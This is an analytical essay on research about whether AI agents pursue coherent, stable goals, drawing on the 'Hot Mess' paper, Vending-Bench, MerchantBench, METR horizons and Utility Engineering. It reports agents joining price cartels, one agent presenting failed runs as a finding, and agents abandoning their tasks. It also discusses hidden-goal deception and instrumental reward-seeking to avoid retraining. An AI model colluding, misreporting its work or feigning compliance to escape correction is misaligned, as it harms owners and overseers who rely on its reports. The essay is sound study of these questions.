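The paper's abstract also reports that larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings. To compare sizes, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the quick questions but higher error-incoherence on the slowest group, because variance shrank more slowly with size than bias did. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU. Its error-incoherence rose slightly with size in the hardest of the five groups and fell in the other four. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such rise.

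In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (February 4, 2026), RobertM wrote that the abstract describes these results selectively, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. He softened an earlier version of this claim after David Johnston pointed out that Sonnet 4 was more consistent than OpenAI's smaller models on some tasks and less consistent on others. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of the three settings in the relevant figure show a clear rise with intelligence. But one of those two is his own 2023 survey of opinions, and the other uses tiny networks trained on an artificial problem. The results for real language models are mixed, as the blog post about the paper now says.

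The rise on hard questions may simply follow from the arithmetic of the pass-or-fail case. Another attempt helps a small model little if it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. It helps a larger model much more if that model is right half the time, but the measure counts its improvement over the small model as more incoherence. On easy questions, the remaining errors may be ones that increasing model size won't fix. Some may be mistakes in the answer key, which would count as bias in a model that always answered correctly. Hägele and colleagues assumed that the key had no mistakes.

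### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

The artificial problem addresses the coherent-optimizer premise more directly. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that is learning to optimize gets better first at aiming for the right target or at reaching it reliably. They recorded 20,000 paths of a simple optimizer that moves downhill in fixed-length steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each path started at a random point and ran for 4,096 steps. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict each step from the current position. The networks had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and they read and wrote the positions as strings of digits.

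After training, each network started from 4,096 different points and used its own predictions to move toward the minimum for 2,048 steps. Error-incoherence rose over those steps for networks of every size. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and ended closer to the minimum, but increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over a long series of actions.

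RobertM replied that the small networks missed the bottom because they could not reach it, not because they were inclined to go elsewhere. He thought the experiment provides almost no evidence about a superintelligent system with a bad goal. Johnston thought the faster fall in bias is at least some evidence that models learn the right target first, and that the open question is how strong that evidence is. Sohl-Dickstein defended toy systems in general. Trends in how error falls with model size have often held from very small models to very large ones, and he expects such measurements to predict the failures of advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

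Two details of the design weaken the result, even as evidence about toy systems. First, the networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a second run from the same point would have been identical to the first. This experiment therefore measured variance across starting points, while the others measured it across repeated runs. Second, the optimizer the networks imitated takes steps of fixed length, so it hovers around the minimum and can't settle exactly there. A perfect imitation would do the same, and its small remaining error would be mostly variance. Some of the shift toward variance in the larger networks may therefore come from imitating the optimizer well.

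### Newer agents

Claude Sonnet 4 and the other models in these experiments are now more than a year old. Studies of newer agents also repeat their runs, but they measure consistency differently, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets covering web research and customer service. They define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its probability of passing.

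| Pass rate on a task | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | undefined | 1 |

An agent that improves from 50 to 90 percent becomes more consistent by this measure and more incoherent by the other. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. They also found that as the research tasks got harder, some models became steadily more consistent and others steadily less so.

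A high consistency score may also mean only that the agent always fails. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test in which agents work out how a circuit behaves and rebuild it, two models each scored nearly the same on both attempts because both scores were close to zero. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models and reports that consistent behaviour usually went with correct answers, but not on hard questions, where the models were wrong in 52 of the 61 cases in which they behaved consistently. That is partly by definition, since a question counted as hard only if the models usually got it wrong. Still, it shows that agents can fail repeatably on hard questions, contrary to what the trend in *The Hot Mess of AI* might suggest.

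Some newer studies publish enough figures for a rough estimate of error-incoherence. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate the buttons and menus of a computer screen, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 percent of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3 percent of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. Because the two totals were equal, half of those changes, or 8.65 percent of the tasks, went from failure to success. The model had failed 47.5 percent of the tasks in the first run, so about 18 percent of the failed tasks (8.65/47.5) passed in the second run, and the rest failed again.

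Figures for the strongest recent agents support the same conclusion. In October 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks, with five attempts per task and partial credit for incomplete work. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3 percent of the credit on average. Its scores on the same task had a typical spread (standard deviation) of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra. These averages and the variation in scores between tasks imply that error-incoherence was between about 10 and 33 percent for Opus 5.5 and between about 3 and 17 percent for Astra. The ranges are wide because the published averages do not show whether a few tasks account for most of the spread.

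So most of the error on this benchmark recurred from run to run, even though the median Opus run took 160 steps. This does not refute the finding about length, because nobody compared consistency between shorter and longer runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose tasks that were hard for current models, which favours repeated failure. They replaced any run that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, so the data may leave out some runs in which the agent was repeating itself without making progress. Still, the estimates are evidence against a general rule that capable agents fail mainly at random on long, difficult tasks.

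### The dispute over the word

RobertM's main complaint, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, was that the paper and the blog post define incoherence in a narrow technical way and then draw conclusions that need the ordinary meaning. He wrote that a rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question are both extremely coherent by the technical definition. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but said someone would first have to specify what the rock was supposed to achieve.

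One commenter compared the paper to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", in which researchers name a piece of mathematics after something familiar from human minds, run experiments on the mathematics, and then announce a discovery about minds. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to show that the mathematics and the thing it is named after are alike in the ways that matter.

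Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes to act at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability can't be exploited, while one who always plays scissors soon loses to anyone who notices. If an examiner marked "rock" as the right answer, the random player's error-incoherence would be 50 percent and the scissors player's would be 0. This is a good reason not to apply the measure to negotiation, security or creative writing, where varied behaviour can be an advantage. It is a weak objection to the paper's own tests, because most of them have a fixed right answer and choosing at random doesn't help to find it.

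The authors accepted part of the criticism. One wrote in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The same author listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper.

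The revisions mostly make the claims narrower. The abstract that Hägele and colleagues submitted to the ICLR conference says that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The revised abstract says this only of the models' failures. The blog post used to say that greater scale does not imply "supercoherence", but now says only that it does not imply more coherent errors. A new passage explains that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. However, the abstract still ends by predicting that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently.

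### From inconsistent errors to unstable goals

That prediction depends on a link between how consistent a model's errors are and how stable its goal is, and the link is weak in both directions. A programming agent may keep trying to repair the same fault throughout every run, attempt a different repair each time, and succeed in half of the runs. Its error-incoherence is then 50 percent, although it never lost its goal. Conversely, an agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction in the same way every time has an error-incoherence of 0, but this shows only that it misunderstands the instruction. An agent that abandons its task at the same point in every run would also score 0, although it has no goal persistence.

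The tasks in the paper also barely test goal persistence. A model answering a science question has nothing to pursue beyond the answer. The software agents had to keep working for up to 250 messages, but the researchers recorded only which tests passed, not whether an agent had stopped trying to pass them. Most of the failures were probably execution failures, which are weak evidence against the premise even when they vary widely.

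RobertM objected that the paper assumes away deceptive systems, which would behave well until they had a chance to act on a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something its developers did not want. But the bias would show up only in tests that gave the system both a reason and an opportunity to act on its goal. A system with a hidden goal of getting more computing power would not advance that goal by giving wrong answers about chemistry. Its mistakes on GPQA would be ordinary ones and could vary as much as any other model's.

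The safety questions come closest to asking about goals. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. This example is not typical, since they chose it for being among the most variable in the set. In another version, they removed the answer options, converted the replies into numerical representations of their meaning, and measured how widely these were scattered. The scatter generally grew with the length of the reasoning. These results are some evidence that 2025 models had no settled view about their own survival that they would state in every run. But what a model writes when asked may differ from what it does in the middle of a long job.

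The authors themselves warn about one kind of consistent failure that their experiments could not have revealed. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + flaw in the training objective.

Suppose a developer wants a vending agent to make a profit but rewards it for revenue. If the agent sells too little because it forgets to restock, that error belongs to the first part. If it learns to sell drinks below cost to raise revenue, that belongs to the second. The researchers believed that GPQA and SWE-bench had no meaningful gap between the score and what people wanted, so the second part was close to zero. Low bias on those tests is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose developers have rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues argue that research on badly specified rewards becomes relatively more important if capable AI is more likely to be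 a hot mess than to pursue the wrong goal coherently. This case for shifting priorities depends on the same weak link between inconsistent errors and unstable goals.

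## Whether incoherence shrinks as models improve

Hägele and colleagues mostly compared models of different sizes on questions and short programming tasks. They did not test whether agents stick to long jobs for longer as companies release better models, which should happen if the capability-gap view is right. Several groups have checked this by giving successive models the same long job. But most of them score how well the job turned out, so a low score may reflect either drift or poor choices.

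### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 is a longer, less forgiving version of Andon Labs' original test. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now has to run the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders, and its instructions state exactly how Andon Labs will score it.

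By late September 2026, the averages over five or six runs included these, with the older models at the top of each column:

| OpenAI | Anthropic | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: $7,524 | Claude Opus 4.6: $8,018 | Grok 4.3: $35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | Claude Opus 4.7: $10,937 | Grok 4.5: $3,887 |
| GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 | Claude Opus 5: $11,182 | Grok 4.6: $9,047 |
| GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 | Claude Opus 5.5: $9,235 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

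Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record scores and found that the record rises by about $822 a month. It also noticed that the top models tend to find good prices, by haggling or looking for other suppliers, and to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse.

The remark about steady tool use is better evidence of goal persistence than any of the scores. Suppose one agent clears $25 a day for the whole year and makes $9,125. Another clears $52 a day for 182 days, then abandons the machine and pays the $2 daily fee for the other 183, making $9,098. Their scores are almost the same, although the second agent gave up halfway through. A chart of their balances would show the difference, because the first balance rises all year and the second falls slightly after day 182. An agent stuck in a loop may also call tools every day, but one that keeps calling tools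 while its balance keeps rising is almost certainly still running the business.

Part of the improvement since the original test may come from better notes and reminders rather than better models. This doesn't affect comparisons within the Grok column, where all four models did the same job with the same tools. But even those scores don't show why a model did well or poorly. A model could end the year with $35 because it stopped trying to sell drinks, or because it kept paying a dishonest supplier.

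The leading models still earn far less than a strong human strategy could, which Andon Labs puts at roughly $63,000 for the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra gained about $41 a day, while that strategy would gain about $171. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, but steady growth isn't guaranteed. An agent that already works steadily all year can't close the gap by working more days. It would have to buy more cheaply, choose better products or set better prices, so the remaining gap is probably mostly due to a lack of business skill.

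### Newer models that earn less

If the score measured coherence alone, Claude Opus 5.5 would seem less coherent than Opus 5. The $1,947 difference may be partly chance, because Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5.

Models also differ in what they are willing to do for money. In a version of the test where several agents run competing machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Refusing to collude cannot explain its lower score when it ran a machine alone, because it had no competitors. But if an owner would not want prices fixed, a model that refuses to fix them could earn less while doing its job more faithfully. An agent might also lose money because it refuses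 to lie to suppliers, though Opus 5.5 did not refuse, or because it suspects that the shop is a simulation and stops taking it seriously. Only the last of these would be a loss of goal persistence.

Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, about half as much as Opus 5, though it was one of the two best models when Epoch AI tested models on its own office work that autumn. A model that is better at most things can evidently be worse at running a vending machine. Among the best models, the score now depends on haggling, scruples and attitudes to risk as well as the ability to keep going, so a gap of a few thousand dollars is weak evidence of a difference in coherence.

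### Longer tasks

Time horizons measure difficulty. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the agent's chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours is

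p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, an agent with a horizon of 4 hours has an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 16-hour task.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

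A one-week horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, so one that works five times as fast would need only 8 hours for a 40-hour task. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending machine, and much of that year consists of similar days. It is therefore a better test of whether an agent keeps going, while METR's tasks better test whether it can do hard work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

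Time horizons still provide some evidence about goal persistence, because an agent can't finish a task it has abandoned for good. If it finishes half of its week-long tasks, then at most half of those runs failed because it abandoned the goal. The true share could be much lower, since a simple mistake can also ruin a run. Making fewer such mistakes can lengthen the time horizon without any change in persistence.

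### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026, the best agents were finishing so many of METR's tasks that it had become hard to measure how good they were. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of the 16-hour tasks, and the set contains nothing longer. The formula gives a horizon of 64 hours if b is 1 and about 116 hours if b is 0.7. Both curves fit the result equally well, and only longer tasks could show which is right. In March, METR (2026) had found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of older models less.

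*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon of leading models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

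The pace is hard to compare with earlier estimates because the estimates depend on the tasks used. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would mean growth of about 17-fold in a year. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, but a difference in tasks alone could account for the apparent slowdown.

Models did less well on open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as it can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to check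 whether a research direction was worth choosing, and finding out may take months.

These failures look like poor judgement, because a model that designs a useless test has done what METR asked, but badly. They are still relevant to the capability-gap view, because Soares made his claim about large, novel projects, where feedback is usually slow and unclear.

### How firm the trend is

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or, when nobody succeeded, on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this matters. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' margins of error by 14 percent. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all too high or all too low, by as much as individual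 people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too low by the same factor, so is every horizon, and correcting the error leaves the doubling time unchanged. With a factor of 2.3, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 hours becomes a rise from 23 to 46 hours, which is still one doubling.

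An error that grows with task difficulty would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. For example, the people who did the hardest tasks may also have been the most skilled. If they needed 20 hours for a task that would take a typical expert 40, while the times for easy tasks were about right, METR would be underestimating the newest models most, and the true trend would be steeper. The evidence that agents improve quickly on tasks of this kind is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact length of task they can do.

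It is also uncertain how far the trend applies outside METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

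Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. METR points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code, which a newcomer lacks. An agent may therefore fail at real work while still pursuing the goal, so a shorter horizon there does not mean that agents drift more.

### Online shops with delayed feedback

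*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that agents still get worse over long runs. In it, agents run a simulated online shop for 365 days, using data on 98,843 real products. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and it can list up to 50 products. It holds no stock, so when a customer orders something, it immediately pays a supplier, but it receives the customer's money only after delivery and a further delay. Refunds and bad reviews also come later, so an agent may sell many units of a poor product before it finds out.

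Shi and colleagues gave the agent a chance to act every 12 simulated hours. To measure whether it kept working, they found the 30-day period in which it used the fewest of these chances. They tested eight models, with three runs in each of two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds memory, planning, code execution and a way to save useful procedures.

| | Final assets, ReAct (thousand yuan) | Final assets, Hermes (thousand yuan) | Change with Hermes | Chances used in worst 30 days, ReAct | Chances used in worst 30 days, Hermes |
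|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | +29% | 99% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | +12% | 45% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 | +64% | 53% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | −4% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 | +42% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | +188% | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 | +71% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 | +155% | 31% | 33% |

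Three people with no experience running an online shop averaged 217,610 yuan and never missed a chance to act. The best combination of model and scaffold made 27 percent as much. A simple program that checked the shop every day, removed products that didn't sell and replaced them using the daily market report ended with 24,480 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations.

Some of these runs contain real losses of goal persistence. On day 104, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 decided that its shop could not recover, although it still had options to try. It then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act. Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its shop in a very similar way in the original Vending-Bench. Other agents became less active without giving up. In the minimal scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68 percent of the windows in the first quarter of the year and 23 percent in the last. It spent a growing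 share of its remaining effort checking its suppliers and rarely looked for new products.

Other agents had the right goal but acted on a false belief. One running on Claude Opus 4.8 thought removing its weaker products would send more customers to the rest. Each product in this simulation has its own demand, so every removal lost sales. The shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. On day 282, a Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots. It noticed the mistake only when the simulation continued past that day. Restating the goal would not have helped either agent, though a correct date in the notes would have helped the second.

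GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of an agent that kept working without doing well. In the minimal scaffold, it acted in at least 99 percent of the windows in every month and made 7,257 tool calls, compared with 8,311 for people. It still ended with less than a fifth of their money because its shop was too small. It made about 38 yuan per order, compared with about 23 for people, but sold only 996 items, while they sold 9,442. With Hermes, it was inactive on more days but sold three times as many items and made more money.

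The most profitable combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, used only 22 percent of its chances in its worst month. Steady activity is therefore a poor guide to profit, and some inactivity may be harmless. The combination's results also varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation equal to 55 percent of the average.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a similar test from August, includes failures that came too early to be drift. Eighteen models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times its starting money, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two runs of GPT-5.5 had failed by day 17, before they received any money from sales. The model had spent all its cash, probably because it misjudged how long customers' payments take to arrive. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 averaged a profit of about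 $7,000 over the year.

### Real businesses and office work

Andon Labs also tests agents on real customers, as it did with its office vending machines. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742. They made 12 sales between them, and ten sold nothing. Santa Picked Up, run by an Anthropic model, made four sales and lost $177. Exhibit Volume, run by an OpenAI model, had no customers and the smallest loss, $18.

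These poor results are weak evidence of incoherence, because an agent that puts up a website and forgets about it will sell nothing, and so will one that spends every day advertising a product nobody wants. The agent that tried least may even have lost the least money. New businesses started by people often lose money at first too, and a fair comparison would need people with the same budget and time. Finding out whether an agent had drifted would require looking at what it did after the first week without a customer. If it changed its prices, advertisements or product, it was still trying to make a profit.

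The evidence from Epoch AI is clearer because its staff examined the work itself. They gave models some of their own regular tasks, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, since someone would have had to correct or reject the work on every task.

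In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. Both models stayed on task and finished, but they lacked the judgement to see that something was wrong with the result.

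*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models it covered met the standard for employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, had trouble identifying the main findings and tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

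Relying on a first attempt is harder to classify than the other faults. The agent hasn't taken up a different goal, but it has stopped pursuing its current one while there is still plenty to gain. If it also thinks its own draft is better than a superior human one, it may stop because it believes it has finished. Even a determined person with equally poor taste would stop at the same point.

### How far the capability-gap prediction has held

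The prediction has held well for the kind of failure that started the argument. In early 2025, even the best model often stopped selling long before the run ended. The leading models of September 2026 kept a harder version of the same business going for a full simulated year. The hot mess theory, applied to goal persistence, would have implied the opposite.

The improvement has held less well across different jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 ranked fourth and sixth on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. On *MerchantBench*, Sol worked steadily all year in one scaffold and less steadily in the other, while GLM-5.2 used 53 and 63 percent of its chances in its worst months. Vending-Bench has also been public since February 2025, so companies have had time to train their models on similar tasks. Defenders of the capability-gap view expect this kind of pressure, but such training would make Vending-Bench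 results a poor guide to unfamiliar work. Nobody has yet published *MerchantBench* results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would help show whether the fading is going away there too.

The two scaffolds in *MerchantBench* also allow a rough version of the test for whether incoherence is a temporary gap or a permanent dependence on outside support. If better models need less support, they should gain less from Hermes. The two models that earned the most in the minimal scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, gained 29 and 12 percent, while the one that earned the least, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained 155 percent. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. Kimi K2.6 gained nothing, and with three runs per combination of model and scaffold, a model that was unlucky in the minimal scaffold will seem to gain a lot from any change. Hermes also lets agents run code, which helps with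 arithmetic as well as memory. A better experiment would add and remove only the notes and reminders.

Soares predicted that persistence would improve, but he also said that poor performance on long, novel tasks and a lack of wanting were more or less the same fact. The results of 2026 make this second claim doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol ran its online shop almost as busily as people did but made less than a fifth as much money. The models that Epoch AI tested finished their assignments, but its staff would have sent the work back. Models seem to have become persistent before developing the judgement to use that persistence well. Soares could reply that he defined wanting by results, so an agent that achieves a fifth of what is possible wants profit only weakly, but that defence would make his thesis nearly true by definition.

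## Whether agents that stay on task pursue stable goals

An agent that runs a shop busily for a year is presumably pursuing some goal, but its persistence does not show which one. The goal is especially hard to identify in Vending-Bench 2, because the prompt, which Andon Labs has published, instructs the agent to maximize its bank balance and states that only the balance at the end of the year will count. An agent would buy drinks cheaply and sell them at a profit whether it was following its prompt, wanted a high score, or simply wanted money.

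These agents fit the coherent-optimizer premise to different degrees. An agent that follows its prompt keeps its goal only until the owner changes the text. It may satisfy the modest version of the premise during a run, but it has no reason to resist a new assignment. An agent that seeks reward, meaning a good mark from whatever scores its work, could keep that aim across many assignments, whether it is selling drinks or repairing software. An agent that wants money regardless of its assigned job is the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

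### Changing the prompt, the grader or the job

Suppose that halfway through the year the owner tells the agent to give its remaining drinks to a school. An agent that follows its prompt will donate them all, while one that wants money has a reason to keep some. A reward-seeker will probably donate them all too, because it can guess that the new instruction changes how it will be graded. To distinguish it from the obedient agent, an experimenter has to keep the prompt fixed and change what the agent believes its grader rewards.

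A change of setting can expose an unintended goal that happened to match the intended one during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right instead, which works just as well when the coin is on the right. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in more than 100 ways and observed them in over 250 environments not covered in training. They write that such agents often pursue unintended goals in new surroundings, and that researchers have lacked a principled way to predict which goals.

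| | The owner changes the prompt | The agent comes to believe its grader rewards something else | The agent gets a new job that nobody grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its prompt | Pursues the new instruction | Carries on as before | Does the new job |
| Seeks reward | Complies if it expects a better mark | Does what it thinks the grader rewards | Hard to predict |
| Wants money | Keeps trying to make money | Carries on, unless a good mark helps it get money later | Steers the job toward money |

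The exception in the bottom row is a serious difficulty. An agent with a goal of its own may try to please its grader because its developers would retrain it after a bad mark. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking. It looks the same as wanting reward as an end in itself while someone is grading the agent, and their definition deliberately does not separate the two.

### Consistent answers to paired questions

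The demanding version of the premise also requires an agent to rank outcomes consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models do this. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two events it would prefer, then repeated the question with the order reversed and combined the answers.

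From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome. Since a model does not always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks X over Y is

P = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ turns a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the distance is 1, and the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time.

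Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle like the taxi passenger's. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the value they put on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the values they put on individual Democratic candidates winning.

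This supports the demanding version of the premise, and the hot mess theory would have led people to expect the opposite. But the question design hides some kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a model always picks the parrot when it comes first and picks it 40 percent of the time when it comes second. Its combined figure is 70 percent, the same as for a model that picks the parrot 70 percent of the time in either position. Mazeika and colleagues combine the two orders so that a habit of answering "A" isn't mistaken for a preference. That is sensible for estimating an average ranking, but less helpful for predicting what an agent will do when it reads two wholesalers' offers once, in whatever order they arrive.

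The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not report having no preference. An agent like Thornley's, which cannot rank the station against the hospital, would have had to name one anyway. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and took this as a sign of completeness, though they granted that decisiveness alone doesn't show that the choices are consistent with one another. An experimenter could check for such gaps in preference by allowing "no preference" as an answer, then slightly improving one option and seeing whether the model still gave that answer.

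### Stated preferences and conduct

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured what models say they prefer. To test whether those preferences guide freer decisions, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. That is far better than picking at random, but in more than a third of their answers the models chose something they had ranked lower.

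Stated preferences can also conflict. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such bias when someone asks it directly. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o finished with less money on average than it started with. A model can evidently have preferences orderly enough for researchers to calculate exchange rates from them and still be unable to run a simulated vending business profitably.

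One finding by Mazeika and colleagues counts against stable goals, although they read it differently. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to 60 months later. The larger the model, the better its answers fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum A due in t months is worth A / (1 + kt) today. With k at 0.1, $1,500 in ten months is worth $750, so the model takes the $1,000. If both payments are moved 30 months later, the $1,000 is worth 1,000/4 = $250 and the $1,500 is worth 1,500/5 = $300, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,500. If it keeps discounting this way as the months pass, it will change its mind before the first payment arrives, and someone could charge it once to switch to the $1,500 and again to switch back. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage each month would not reverse its choice as time passes.

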